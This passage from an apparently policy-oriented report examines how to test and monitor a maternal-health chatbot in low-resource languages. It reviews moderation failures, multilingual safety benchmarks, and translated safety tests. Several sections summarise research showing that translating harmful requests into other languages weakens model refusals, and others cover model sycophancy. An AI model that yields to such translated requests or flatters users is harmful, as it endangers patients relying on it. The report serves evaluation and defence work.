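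The midwives could do the same with the first month's conversations. Until they have compared a guardrail's judgements with their own in both dialects, the health service should use it only to choose extra conversations for them to read. The service should never use the guardrail to decide which conversations they can skip.

### What happened in social media moderation

For nearly two decades, social media companies have released products in many languages and monitored them afterwards. Their worst failure was in Myanmar. About 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook by 2018, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). That year, Reuters found that only two people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 spoke Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove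 more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. United Nations investigators later called Facebook's response to hate speech there slow and ineffective.

Facebook then paid the consultancy BSR to review its conduct. BSR carried out the review between May and September 2018 and kept control of the text. Warofka (2018) responded for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, accepting BSR's conclusion that before 2018 Facebook "weren't doing enough" to stop people using it to incite violence. By November, Facebook had hired 99 native speakers to review posts, about one for every 200,000 users (Facebook, 2018). BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) recommended that Facebook keep supporting Myanmar's move to Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. Many phones there used an older system called Zawgyi, and software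 designed for Unicode garbled their messages.

Facebook had more evidence about real use in Myanmar than any test could have supplied, but it had too few people who could read that evidence, and it hired most of them after the violence. A health service that wants to avoid this mistake should have reviewers who can read the language in place before it lets anyone use the system.

Hiring speakers of a language does not ensure that moderators understand the posts they review. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. They interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Companies often assumed that anyone who speaks a language can review all its varieties. A Tunisian moderator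 might have to judge posts from the Gulf, and a few Quechua speakers had to cover varieties that differ greatly. Some moderators in the Tamil study did not know the original language and read English machine translations instead.

Moderators told the researchers they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves roughly 30 to 40 seconds for each, far too little time to read a conversation about a difficult pregnancy.

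Imported rules also caused errors. Platforms did not act on caste-based abuse in Tamil because their American policies did not mention caste. Quechua moderators received one company's rules through Spanish, and harmful Quechua terms with no Spanish equivalent stayed online because they broke no written rule. TikTok instead adapted its rules to each country. For example, it allowed posts about the stimulant plant khat in Kenya but not in Tanzania. This approach respects local law but can silence people who challenge local norms, and some moderators could not remember which rule applied where.

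JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, is a more encouraging example. It relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them posts in their native language from a country they know. Elswah and colleagues found that its three million users, far fewer than Facebook's, were largely satisfied. The researchers doubt that the method would work at a much larger scale, but a chatbot for one region doesn't need it to.

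Some people told researchers that they posted in Quechua rather than Spanish because companies often left Quechua unmoderated. This gave activists a way around censorship, but someone trying to extract dangerous advice from a chatbot could exploit the same gap.

Moderation can fail for reasons other than language. In an investigation before Kenya's 2022 election, Facebook approved advertisements containing hate speech in both English and Swahili. Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can’t Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, treats this as a sign that safeguards fail in poorly supported languages, although they also failed in English. Her example from Nigeria supports this claim better, because developers of hate-speech filters there greatly overestimated how well their filters would handle political posts that mix languages or use Nigerian Pidgin.

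Outsiders could build better tools if companies let them. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. The obstacles they found included companies' control over user data and a lack of investment, as well as the shortage of text. The health service needs the conversation logs to monitor the system, so it should make sure that its contract provides them.

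### What the EU makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report on moderation twice a year. Under Article 42, they must state how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states, and describe the moderators' qualifications and language skills. They must also report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. The AI Act's monitoring duty does not require a breakdown by language.

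These reports have revealed some gaps. The first one from X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2023, listed more than 2,000 moderators working in English but only a handful each for Italian, Dutch and Polish. The Act sets no minimum, so X broke no rule merely by having so few. Headcounts are easy to misread because a moderator who works in three languages may be counted three times. Accuracy figures mean little unless the company explains who decided which removals were correct.

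The duty covers only the official languages of EU countries, so a platform need not report how many people moderate Tamil, Quechua or Kiswahili, even for users in Europe. The duty also does not apply to a health service's own chatbot. The health service could still write a similar duty into its contract, requiring the supplier to report, for each dialect, how many reviewers it employs, what they know about medicine, and how often its filters were wrong.

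### Objections, and what limited release can offer in reply

The first patients carry the risk of a chatbot that nobody has fully tested. Supporters can answer that the first patients to take a new medicine also carry this risk, in small groups with consent and supervision. But medical trials also have ethics committees, and a software release may not. MATRI's live pilot assigned almost 15,000 users to the new chatbot on a working platform, and the university's ethics board decided that analysing the data, with identifying details removed, was not research on human subjects. Two ethics committees approved a separate trial. A health service should ask for approval of the release itself, tell women plainly that they are trying out a machine, and agree beforehand who will pay if it harms someone.

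The release can also begin with women who already see a midwife regularly, so that the chatbot is never their only source of advice. But these women will probably live near a clinic and read well, so a good result for them is weak evidence of how well the chatbot would work for women in remote villages. The later steps have to include those women, a few at a time and with more telephone support.

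A second worry is that the people the chatbot serves worst will complain least. In the MATRI pilot, only about 21% of the users assigned to the new chatbot sent it a meaningful message within two weeks. Monitoring can't show why the others didn't. Those who did write sent more messages than users of the older system, but message counts also rise when a woman has to ask again because the first answer confused her.

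Surveys can also miss the people a service fails. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five farming services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. More than 800 farmers were surveyed, and their willingness to recommend the services was well above the usual level for digital farming services. Yet 33% said that the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. Almost a third of those surveyed had been to university or had another higher qualification, so the figure for ordinary farmers may be higher. The services worked in English, Swahili and Hindi, although many people in Bihar speak Bhojpuri, Maithili or Magahi at home. Farmers who could not use the services in Hindi would rarely appear in a survey of users.

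In Assam, the survey planned by Munjral and colleagues leaves out women who lost a baby or had severe complications in childbirth. This spares grieving women an intrusive call, but some of them may have had the most serious reasons to complain. A midwife who knows the family could later offer such a woman a conversation, and the health service could check its records for patients who used the chatbot and then arrived at hospital too late. The service should also call a few silent users each week and count complaints by dialect. If speakers of one dialect make no complaints, staff should look more closely.

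Patients can't complain about an error they don't recognise, and a fluent answer that gives the wrong week for a check-up looks like a correct one. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes work by the organisation's linguists to appeal against asylum refusals that arose from mistranslations in case files. The applicants had strong reason to object, but someone who can't read the language of the file can't spot the mistake.

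Reviewing only flagged conversations does not reveal missed emergencies. MATRI sent a fixed message in response to 17 of the 781 saved questions. Maternal-health experts checked all 17 and agreed with 15 of its decisions, finding it too cautious in the other two. That is reassuring about false alarms, but none of the 17 could have been an emergency that the chatbot had missed. Reviewing a random sample of conversations can find some of these. The midwives could also occasionally pose as patients and send messages about danger signs in each dialect and script, which would test the whole service, including how quickly a person responds.

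Lastly, reading conversations invades privacy. Women may tell a chatbot about violence at home, an abortion or thoughts of suicide because they believe nobody else will see it. The best reviewer for a small dialect may be a neighbour or relative of the woman who wrote the message. Reviewers for the health service should sign a duty of confidentiality, see messages without names or telephone numbers, and give a colleague any conversation in which they recognise the person. The service can delete messages after a fixed period and keep the supplier from training on them.

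Patients should be able to refuse to have their conversations reviewed and still use the fixed messages and the telephone line. If many refuse, the sample will not represent all users, and the health service should say so when it reports the results. It should not read the conversations of patients who refused, because women who find out may stop asking about the most important symptoms.

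## Whether results in other languages can stand in for a test

The first patients to use a chatbot would face less risk if the health service already knew roughly how it would behave in their language. The supplier may argue that the service does know, because the chatbot got a good safety grade in English and did well in the national language. If behaviour carries over between languages, the midwives might need to write only a few test questions, or none.

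A certifier could treat the English result as the result for the new language, or it could expect a worse result and estimate the drop from facts about the model and the language. Most of the evidence is against treating the results as equal, at least for older and smaller models. Estimates have been fairly accurate for school arithmetic, but that is quite a different task from recognising a dangerous bleed.

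### How much worse models do outside English

The widest comparison covers 79 languages. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) gave ten widely used models the same harmful requests in English and 78 low-resource languages, then looked only at the requests a model had handled safely in English. In the other languages, the models' average rates of unsafe answers to those requests ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

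Excluding the requests that went badly in English removes the failures a model already has there, but not the effect of chance. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 30% of the time in every language, more or less at random. About 30% of the requests that happened to go well in English would still go badly in translation, even though the language made no difference. Real models are less random than that, but chance probably accounts for part of the measured rates. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to describe an earlier analysis of the same data, found that the ten models differed widely. Some became 20 to 25 percentage points less safe outside English, while others were unsafe so often in every language that their rates of unsafe answers rose by less than six points.

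Poor translation can also distort results. Welo Data used commercial machine translation and found the worst results in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families of Africa. Migone found that this pattern overlapped with garbled translation, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the languages themselves. However, models differed in which families they handled worst, and those differences held up under every check.

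The study also offers little help in choosing a model. Migone calculated the rate from the same answers in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. A supplier whose model came third out of ten might have come sixth under another formula. The buyer would do better to ask for the model's answers in the buyer's language.

Welo Data (2026) lists Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company sells multilingual data and evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits if buyers believe the gaps are large. The models are also old, since developers have released several generations since Welo Data (2025) announced results for ten models in 79 languages in November 2025.

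*IndicSafe* tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, using 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation, along with harmless ones for comparison. Native speakers translated the prompts from English, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's answers to a prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

The paper's conclusion from this, that changing the language changes the verdict in nearly 90% of cases, is overstated. All 12 labels have to match, so small inconsistencies add up. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A switch from a safe answer to a refusal also counts as a disagreement, although neither contains anything dangerous. Some changes are probably labeling errors by GPT-4o, whose agreement with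 human labels was respectable but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64). A useful baseline would be how often all 12 labels match when a model gets the same prompt 12 times in one language.

Of the 60,000 answers, 18.7% were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. The models date from 2023 to mid-2025, and the two oldest and smallest, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, gave unsafe answers nearly half the time. A buyer of a current model shouldn't expect failures on that scale, but can't assume it will behave consistently across Hindi and Odia.

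Other research has reached similar conclusions with different methods. Mustafa and Wu cite S-Eval, a benchmark on which safety was 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. It attributes this mainly to developers having too little text in those languages, and too few judgements from native speakers, to train on. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also accepts that safety training can be weaker outside English.

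### Newer models and smaller gaps

The best evidence that results carry over between languages comes from *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got full marks in all four. Both are much newer than the models in *IndicSafe*, though their developers have since released successors. The other 12 models scored an average of only 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and three of them scored slightly higher.

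Those averages slightly understate the gap, because English makes up a quarter of the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it scored about 0.49 in the other three languages. A supplier that uses one of the two top models could still fairly cite the result as evidence that the model refuses well in four languages. A health service would have to decide whether a language with two million speakers is similar enough to those four.

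*Lumen-bench* (2026) compares the performance of 30 models that can operate software tools in other languages with each model's performance in English. With a prompt that stressed ethics, 14 models broke the rules more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often, and 12 showed no difference. The results for Portuguese were similar. With a neutral prompt, the evidence supported a gap for Hindi and Spanish but not for Portuguese. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and its instructions as well as on the language, even for languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

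Gaps seem to have shrunk since 2023. Lemofouet and colleagues report that researchers that year got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages. Gaikwad points out that the 9.3% in the small probe of Llama-3.1-8B is far lower, even though that model is old. However, the two teams used different models and requests, so the difference does not measure progress.

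Some models reverse the usual pattern and are less safe in English than in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested open models in up to 59 languages. On one set of harmful requests, translations succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against four of the models, but requests to Llama succeeded most often in English. The paper concludes that English results do not predict results in other languages. A buyer who knew only a model's English score could not have told whether translated requests would succeed more or less often.

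### When a harmless answer is only a confused one

A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading, because a model that has not understood a request can't do much harm with it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) subtracts the rate of harmful answers in English from the rate in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. A negative difference may reflect poor comprehension rather than safety, so the study also records the share of prompts that the model understood. The difference varied between models in both size and direction, and a buyer could not interpret it without the comprehension figure.

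*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several open models that did not understand prompts in Amharic and repeated them or produced strings of broken characters. A grader looking only for dangerous content could pass such an answer, even though a woman who had asked why her baby was moving less would have learned nothing from it.

Refusals can hide the same problem, as with Qwen2.5-7B's extra refusals of harmless prompts in tests by Al Sahili and colleagues. For every language the supplier cites, the health service should ask how often the model gave a harmful answer, refused a harmless question, and understood what it was asked.

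### Carry-over between similar languages

Safety training carries over to other languages to some extent. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, training in many languages also made models safer in 16 languages left out of the training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone was not enough, even for the same kinds of harm, but that safety transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. So if the patients' language is closely related to the national one, results in the national language are better evidence than results in English. The patients in the example use many borrowed words, but borrowing doesn't make two languages related.

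A model's training data may matter more than whether the languages are related. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models from 2024 and 2025 in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Because weak models often write nonsense in rare languages, the researchers wrote two replies to each prompt themselves, one agreeing with the user and one declining or disagreeing, and calculated which reply each model was more likely to give.

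All six models favoured agreement more often in five languages that are almost absent from this kind of training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 points for Sarvam-M, the largest of the six. But Sarvam-M's developer built it for Indian languages, and it did no worse in a group of 14 low-resource languages, including Hindi and Tamil, than in the well-resourced ones.

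Sarvam-M's good results in "other low-resource languages" would have been badly misleading as evidence for Burmese. The health service should therefore ask the supplier whether the developer trained the model on text in the patients' own language. If the supplier doesn't know, the model's results in better-known languages are weak evidence.

### Predicting a score for an untested language

Even if results differ between languages, a certifier might hope to predict by how much. The most careful attempt is *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), which used school-level arithmetic problems. The answers to these problems are the same in every country, whereas the right dose of a medicine, for example, may differ, so local practice can't explain a lower score in one language.

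The team took 100 problem templates, in which a computer can change details such as names and numbers, and generated 20 problems from each. Native speakers, helped by language models, translated the templates and adapted currencies and units. This produced 30,000 matched problems in 15 languages, from English and Chinese to Icelandic and Marathi. The team then tested 46 open models on them, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

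They analysed the results with a mixed model, a kind of regression that combines measured features with adjustments for whatever those features miss. If p is the chance that a model solves a problem, the equation has roughly this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × model size + b × amount of web text + c × distance from English + d × reasoning + adjustments

Distance from English here means difference in grammar, such as word order. The equation also allows the features to interact, so a large model can, for example, lose less than a small one in a language with little text. It adjusts separately for the model's family, the model itself, the problem, the language, and the combination of model and language.

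The researchers estimated a at 1.77, b at 0.77, c at −0.25 and d at 0.67. Each of the first three is the effect of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in that feature. If an average-sized model without reasoning solves half of a set of problems, a model 3.6 times as large would solve about 85%. The average-sized model would solve roughly 68% if the language had about seven times as much web text, or 44% if the language were one standard deviation further from English. By the researchers' comparison, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

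To test the predictions, the researchers removed one language at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted every model's score in the missing language. The average error was 5.98 percentage points. Assuming that each model would match its average in the other languages gave an error of nearly 10 points. The researchers then added a few templates from the missing language.

| Templates from the new language | Average error for one model (points) | Average error for all models' mean score (points) |
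|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.73 | 1.44 |

One or two templates made the predictions worse, probably because a single problem can be unusually easy or hard. Ten templates reduced the error to 4.19 points, and 20 reduced it to 2.73. Translating ten might take a bilingual person an afternoon, which is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but these results support running a short test rather than skipping the test altogether.

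### Why an average for the language is not enough for a buyer

A language's average score across models shows how hard it is for models in general. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that web text and distance from English explain 92% of the variation in this average between languages. But a model can also do better or worse in one language than its overall ability and the language's difficulty would suggest. The same features explain only 23% of the variation in these differences, and 16% in an alternative version of the analysis.

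Each language's average score across models is useful to a foundation deciding which languages most need better training data. The health service is buying one model for one language, so it needs to know that model's score in that language, and prediction is weakest for individual scores like this.

Suppose the fitted equation predicts that the chatbot's underlying model will solve a problem of typical difficulty 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the language in general would usually put the true figure between 76% and 84%. The uncertainty about this model in this language is more than twice as large, and would put about two-thirds of models between 69% and 88% and about one in 40 below 56%. A buyer can't tell from the features where its model falls.

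The worst predictions were even further off. Judging by its size and the language's features, Apertus-70B, an open model, should have solved 75% of the problems in English, but it solved 23%. English has the most web text of any language. Several other large models did much worse than predicted in Estonian. Counts of web pages are the same for every model, so they can't show that one developer left a language out of its training or that one model has an odd fault. Testing the model directly with ten templates can help reveal such problems.

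Applying the method to the invented language would require extrapolating further. The 15 languages typically have about 25 million web pages each. A language with 25,000 would be about three and a half standard deviations below that, far outside the range in which anyone has checked the equation. A page count also wouldn't account for the two dialects or for patients who type in Latin letters. Many commercial developers keep the size of their models secret, and Enevoldsen and colleagues tested only open models. They also left out mixture-of-experts models, an increasingly common design in which only part of the model processes each word.

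Even the ten templates need someone who speaks the language. Average scores on machine-translated Icelandic problems differed from those on versions that people had checked by more than one point, the limit the researchers had set for treating the two as equivalent.

### Predicting from published papers

*LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to fill gaps in the grid from existing research. A user might ask how well a certain model will translate into Nepali. The system proposes several ways to estimate the answer and assigns each to a group of AI agents, which search papers, look up features of the language and run small calculations. It then combines their findings into a prediction with citations.

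To test the system, the researchers wrote 1,500 questions with answers from a collection of papers, then hid some of those papers from it. The system had to predict scores for six tasks, including translation, summarising and mathematics. Its predictions were off by about 10 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 16 for GPT-4.1 alone. The average error ranged from 5 points for summaries to 20 for mathematics, where GPT-4.1 alone did slightly better, at 18. Even when the remaining papers covered both the language and the model family in question, the error averaged 9.4 points.

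The error on mathematics was much larger than in the work by Enevoldsen and colleagues, but the agents didn't necessarily reason badly. They had to combine papers that used different tests and reported results in different ways, whereas every model in the arithmetic study solved the same problems. A buyer who collects scores from several suppliers' brochures would face the same difficulty.

Half of the questions were about which model or language would do best, and the system got only 21.6% of those right. A health service comparing three suppliers needs that kind of answer. The system runs on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and a newer one might do considerably better. But none of the six tasks covered safety, and even a better model couldn't find safety results that nobody has published.

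### From arithmetic to safety

The relevance of arithmetic scores to a maternal-health chatbot depends on which failure the health service is worried about. A model that can't follow a three-sentence arithmetic problem will probably also struggle with a vague message about swelling and headaches, so low scores are a useful warning that it may miss emergencies.

Models in the arithmetic study were also worse at following instructions in Marathi, where they put the final answer in a box as asked 77.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% in German. A chatbot that must send an approved emergency message word for word depends on the same ability to follow instructions. Shah and colleagues offer some further support for a common cause. In the rarest languages, Qwen's sycophancy rose almost as much on neutral topics (18.2 points) as on dangerous ones (19.8 points).

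Good arithmetic scores are much weaker evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests, because it can understand such a request perfectly and still grant it. Refusal depends on what the developer trained the model to refuse and on any filters around it, and the equation includes neither. Al Sahili and colleagues found that mathematics scores fell in the lower-resource languages. But Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.6% of unsafe prompts in Bengali and only 69.5% in Turkish, the reverse of what the amount of web text would predict, since Turkish has far more.

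Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that strong results on their test are not evidence that a model is usable in a language. Also, if the contract allows the chatbot to miss at most 3% of emergencies, a prediction that is typically wrong by four to six percentage points can't show that the chatbot complies, even if safety turns out to be as predictable as arithmetic.

An experiment could settle how well a model's arithmetic scores in a language predict its safety in that language. Researchers would give the same few dozen models matched arithmetic problems, harmful requests, harmless questions and descriptions of medical emergencies in at least 20 languages, including several with very little web text. Native speakers would check every item and grade the answers. The researchers would then leave out one language at a time and separately predict each model's missed emergencies, harmful answers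 and unnecessary refusals in that language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has already predicted safety for a left-out language, so at least that part is feasible.

The researchers would need to compare their predictions with a simpler guess, the model's average safety in the other languages. If using arithmetic scores in the missing language made the predictions clearly better than that guess, certifiers would have good reason to include those scores in their evidence. The researchers would also have to publish the worst errors for individual models, because an average could hide another case like Apertus.

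Until someone runs such an experiment, the health service can use predictions to save the midwives' time. If three suppliers offer chatbots and one runs on a model that solves only a third of simple problems in the patients' language, the service can drop that one before the midwives write any test questions. The midwives still have to test how the other two respond when a woman writes that she is bleeding.

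## Whether a translated test measures the same thing

A midwife translating the question "I'm 30 weeks pregnant and spotting, should I worry?" can make an obvious mistake, such as choosing a word that means spots on the skin. Even a correct translation can change the test. If the everyday word for bleeding in her language also covers a normal period, the question gives the chatbot less information than the English version did, so it is harder to answer. A set of correct translations may also omit local topics, such as the clay that some of her patients eat.

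A bilingual reader can catch a mistranslation, but detecting a change in difficulty requires many models to answer the same items in both languages. If the test omits a harm, no one can detect the omission from its results.

### Items that change difficulty

Psychologists say an item shows differential item functioning when it is harder in one language than another for test-takers of equal overall ability. In a safety test, the test-taker is a model, its ability is its general tendency to answer safely, and a hard item is one that models often answer unsafely.

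Zhang and colleagues looked for such items among MultiJail's 315 translated prompts. They tested 61 configurations, each of them a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. Every configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. The researchers then fitted an item response model, an equation that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together:

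P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P(safe) is the chance of a safe answer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard the prompt is in English |
| γ | How much harder the language is for models in general |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond everything above |
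| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all fixed at zero, so the other languages are measured against it. Differential item functioning is τ.

Suppose that α = 1, θ = 2, and δ and β are both 0. In English, the bracket equals 2 and the chance of a safe answer is 0.88. If the prompt is translated into a language with γ = 0.3 and τ is 0, the bracket is 1.7 and the chance is 0.85. If τ is 1.2 instead, the bracket falls to 0.5 and the chance to 0.62. Most of the drop from English therefore comes from this one prompt rather than from the language in general.

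A τ of 1.2 is large but not extreme. Half of the gaps that Zhang and colleagues estimated were smaller than 0.46 in either direction, and the largest was 8.56. The effect also depends on α, which averaged 2.7 in their data. At that value, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a safe answer would fall from above 0.99 to about 0.80.

The equation alone can't separate γ from τ. If all 315 prompts became harder in Swahili by the same amount, one could attribute the change equally well to the language as a whole (γ) or to each prompt separately (τ). The researchers therefore chose 40 anchors, prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and held their τ close to zero.

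They tested this choice on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had changed. It worked well when some prompts had become harder and others easier. But when half of the prompts had become harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen anchors had changed, which is worse than choosing at random. The method is good at finding a prompt that behaves unlike the rest, but it could miss a problem that most of the test shares, such as a translator making every request sound more polite.

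Similar changes occur in tests of ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models on translated arithmetic problems in 11 languages and translated exam questions in seven. It ranked the items by difficulty in each language and compared the rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). Agreement was 0.54 for arithmetic and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the exam subjects. Some items kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the ranking. Science and medical questions changed rank less than the others.

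Agreement was much lower, between 0.13 and 0.32, on which items best separate strong models from weak ones. This suggests that if a buyer short of time translated only the 50 items that separate models best in English, many of them would lose that advantage in translation.

### How much of the gap is bad translation

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. They scored the translations with four automatic measures and had native speakers rate all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

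That figure offers limited reassurance because the native speakers judged only 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible. So few bad items can't explain much of the variation across a whole test, however badly each one distorts its own result. Six of the 50 items with the largest gaps were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire" a car became one to warm it, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

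These errors made the models look less safe. In Bengali, only 43% of the answers about the car counted as safe, probably because the models were given a harmless question and helped, and the grader counted the help as a failure. A mistranslation can also make a prompt harmless and easy to pass, so a buyer can't assume that such errors only make models look less safe.

Slang caused problems in several languages besides Bengali. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. A test writer could have avoided this by asking in plain words how to start a car without its key.

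Some prompts changed difficulty although their translations were perfect. Native speakers looked at 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In one, somebody wanted by the FBI was looking for a country without an extradition agreement. Another asked for a politician's Social Security number, which works as an all-purpose identifier in the United States but has no exact equivalent in many countries. In five of the 12, the request also sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. The sample is small, and the native speakers knew they were looking for cultural gaps, so Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible cause.

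With two chatbots to compare rather than 61 configurations, the health service can't fit the equation, but it can do a rough version by hand. The midwives would list every item that a chatbot answered safely in one language but not the other, whether the national language or the patients', and read those translations first. They should also ask each question several times. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so a single answer may mislead.

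### Models that looked least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. This overstates how common the pattern is, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models. The 22 include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's Claude. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language for six of the 16.

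The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A check found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of Grok's answers in the languages examined, so a failure to understand Bengali probably does not explain the gap. The prompts may work better as attacks in English because people wrote them in English, with English slang and American references. If so, the attacks were weaker in Bengali, and Grok is no safer there.

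Zhang and colleagues doubt that a weakness in the prompts explains the results. They argue that such a weakness should affect every developer's models alike, whereas GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a second benchmark. But XSafety's prompts are also translated from English, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation. The researchers accept that only prompts written by native speakers and matched across languages would settle the question.

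The danger for a buyer is that a translated test makes a chatbot look safer than it is. A good result in the patients' language might mean that the chatbot resists harmful requests in that language, or that the translated requests were unlike those a local person would make.

### Predicting the answers in a missing language

The equation can also predict answers that were not used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues judged these predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the equation gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1.

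The AUC was 0.940 when the researchers hid a random fifth of the answers. It averaged 0.875 when they hid a whole language, and was 0.765 for the worst language. Much therefore carries over to a hidden language, because models often fail the same prompts in a tenth language that many of them fail in the other nine.

However, that second figure is 0.875 with or without τ, because nobody can estimate how a prompt changes in a language before testing it there. The prediction rests on each model's general safety and each prompt's general difficulty. The researchers also did not compare it with a simple alternative, the share of safe answers each prompt had received in the other languages.

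AUC measures only whether the answers are in the right order. An equation could order them well and still estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers at 4% when it was 9%. Such a prediction could still help the midwives decide which items to try first.

### An audit in Icelandic

People translated MultiJail, and its languages all have tens of millions of speakers. Smaller languages often get worse translations. Icelandic has only about 400,000 speakers, though it has far more digital text than most languages of that size. Two public leaderboards rank models by their scores on Icelandic tests. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, sampled items from 12 of those tests. Three of the researchers, all with training in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed.

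The sample from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, contained no valid items. In the Icelandic version of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fewer than 10% of the items were valid. By contrast, people had translated and adapted WinoGrande, another common-sense test, and the sample from it contained no severely flawed items.

Two machine translations of the same American science questions into Icelandic differed widely in quality. In one, 20% of the items were valid and 37% were severely flawed, including a question that was just the Icelandic word for "gases" 399 times in a row. In the other, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. The better translation gave people Icelandic names, which is generally a sensible way to adapt a test, but it also changed Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his work on milk.

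Tests reported as human-translated can also contain translation errors. The Belebele paper reports that fluent experts translated its reading test without machine translation, but the Icelandic version of one question translated the correct answer, Turkey the country, as the bird. A buyer should therefore ask to see sample items, whatever the supplier says about who translated them.

Text from native speakers is not enough either. One grammar test treated sentences from speeches in the Icelandic parliament as correct. The transcripts include notes such as "Speaker rings", which mark when the chair rings a bell, and the test presented sentences with these notes in the middle as good Icelandic. A native speaker checking the items would have noticed the misplaced notes.

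The audit has weaknesses, most of which Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators often knew which tests were machine translations, and they had set out to find faults. They agreed poorly on three of the tests, including the two worst, although none of them called any HellaSwag item valid. The MMLU sample had only 28 items. Above all, the team did not measure whether the faults changed any model's rank. The ranks may not have changed, since machine translation changed scores little on average in tests by Rajaee and colleagues.

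Ranking systems correctly is less useful in a safety test than on a leaderboard. If a fifth of the emergency questions are nonsense, the midwives can't tell from the results whether a chatbot's failure rate is 3%, even if the better chatbot still ranks first.

### Knowledge that belongs to one country

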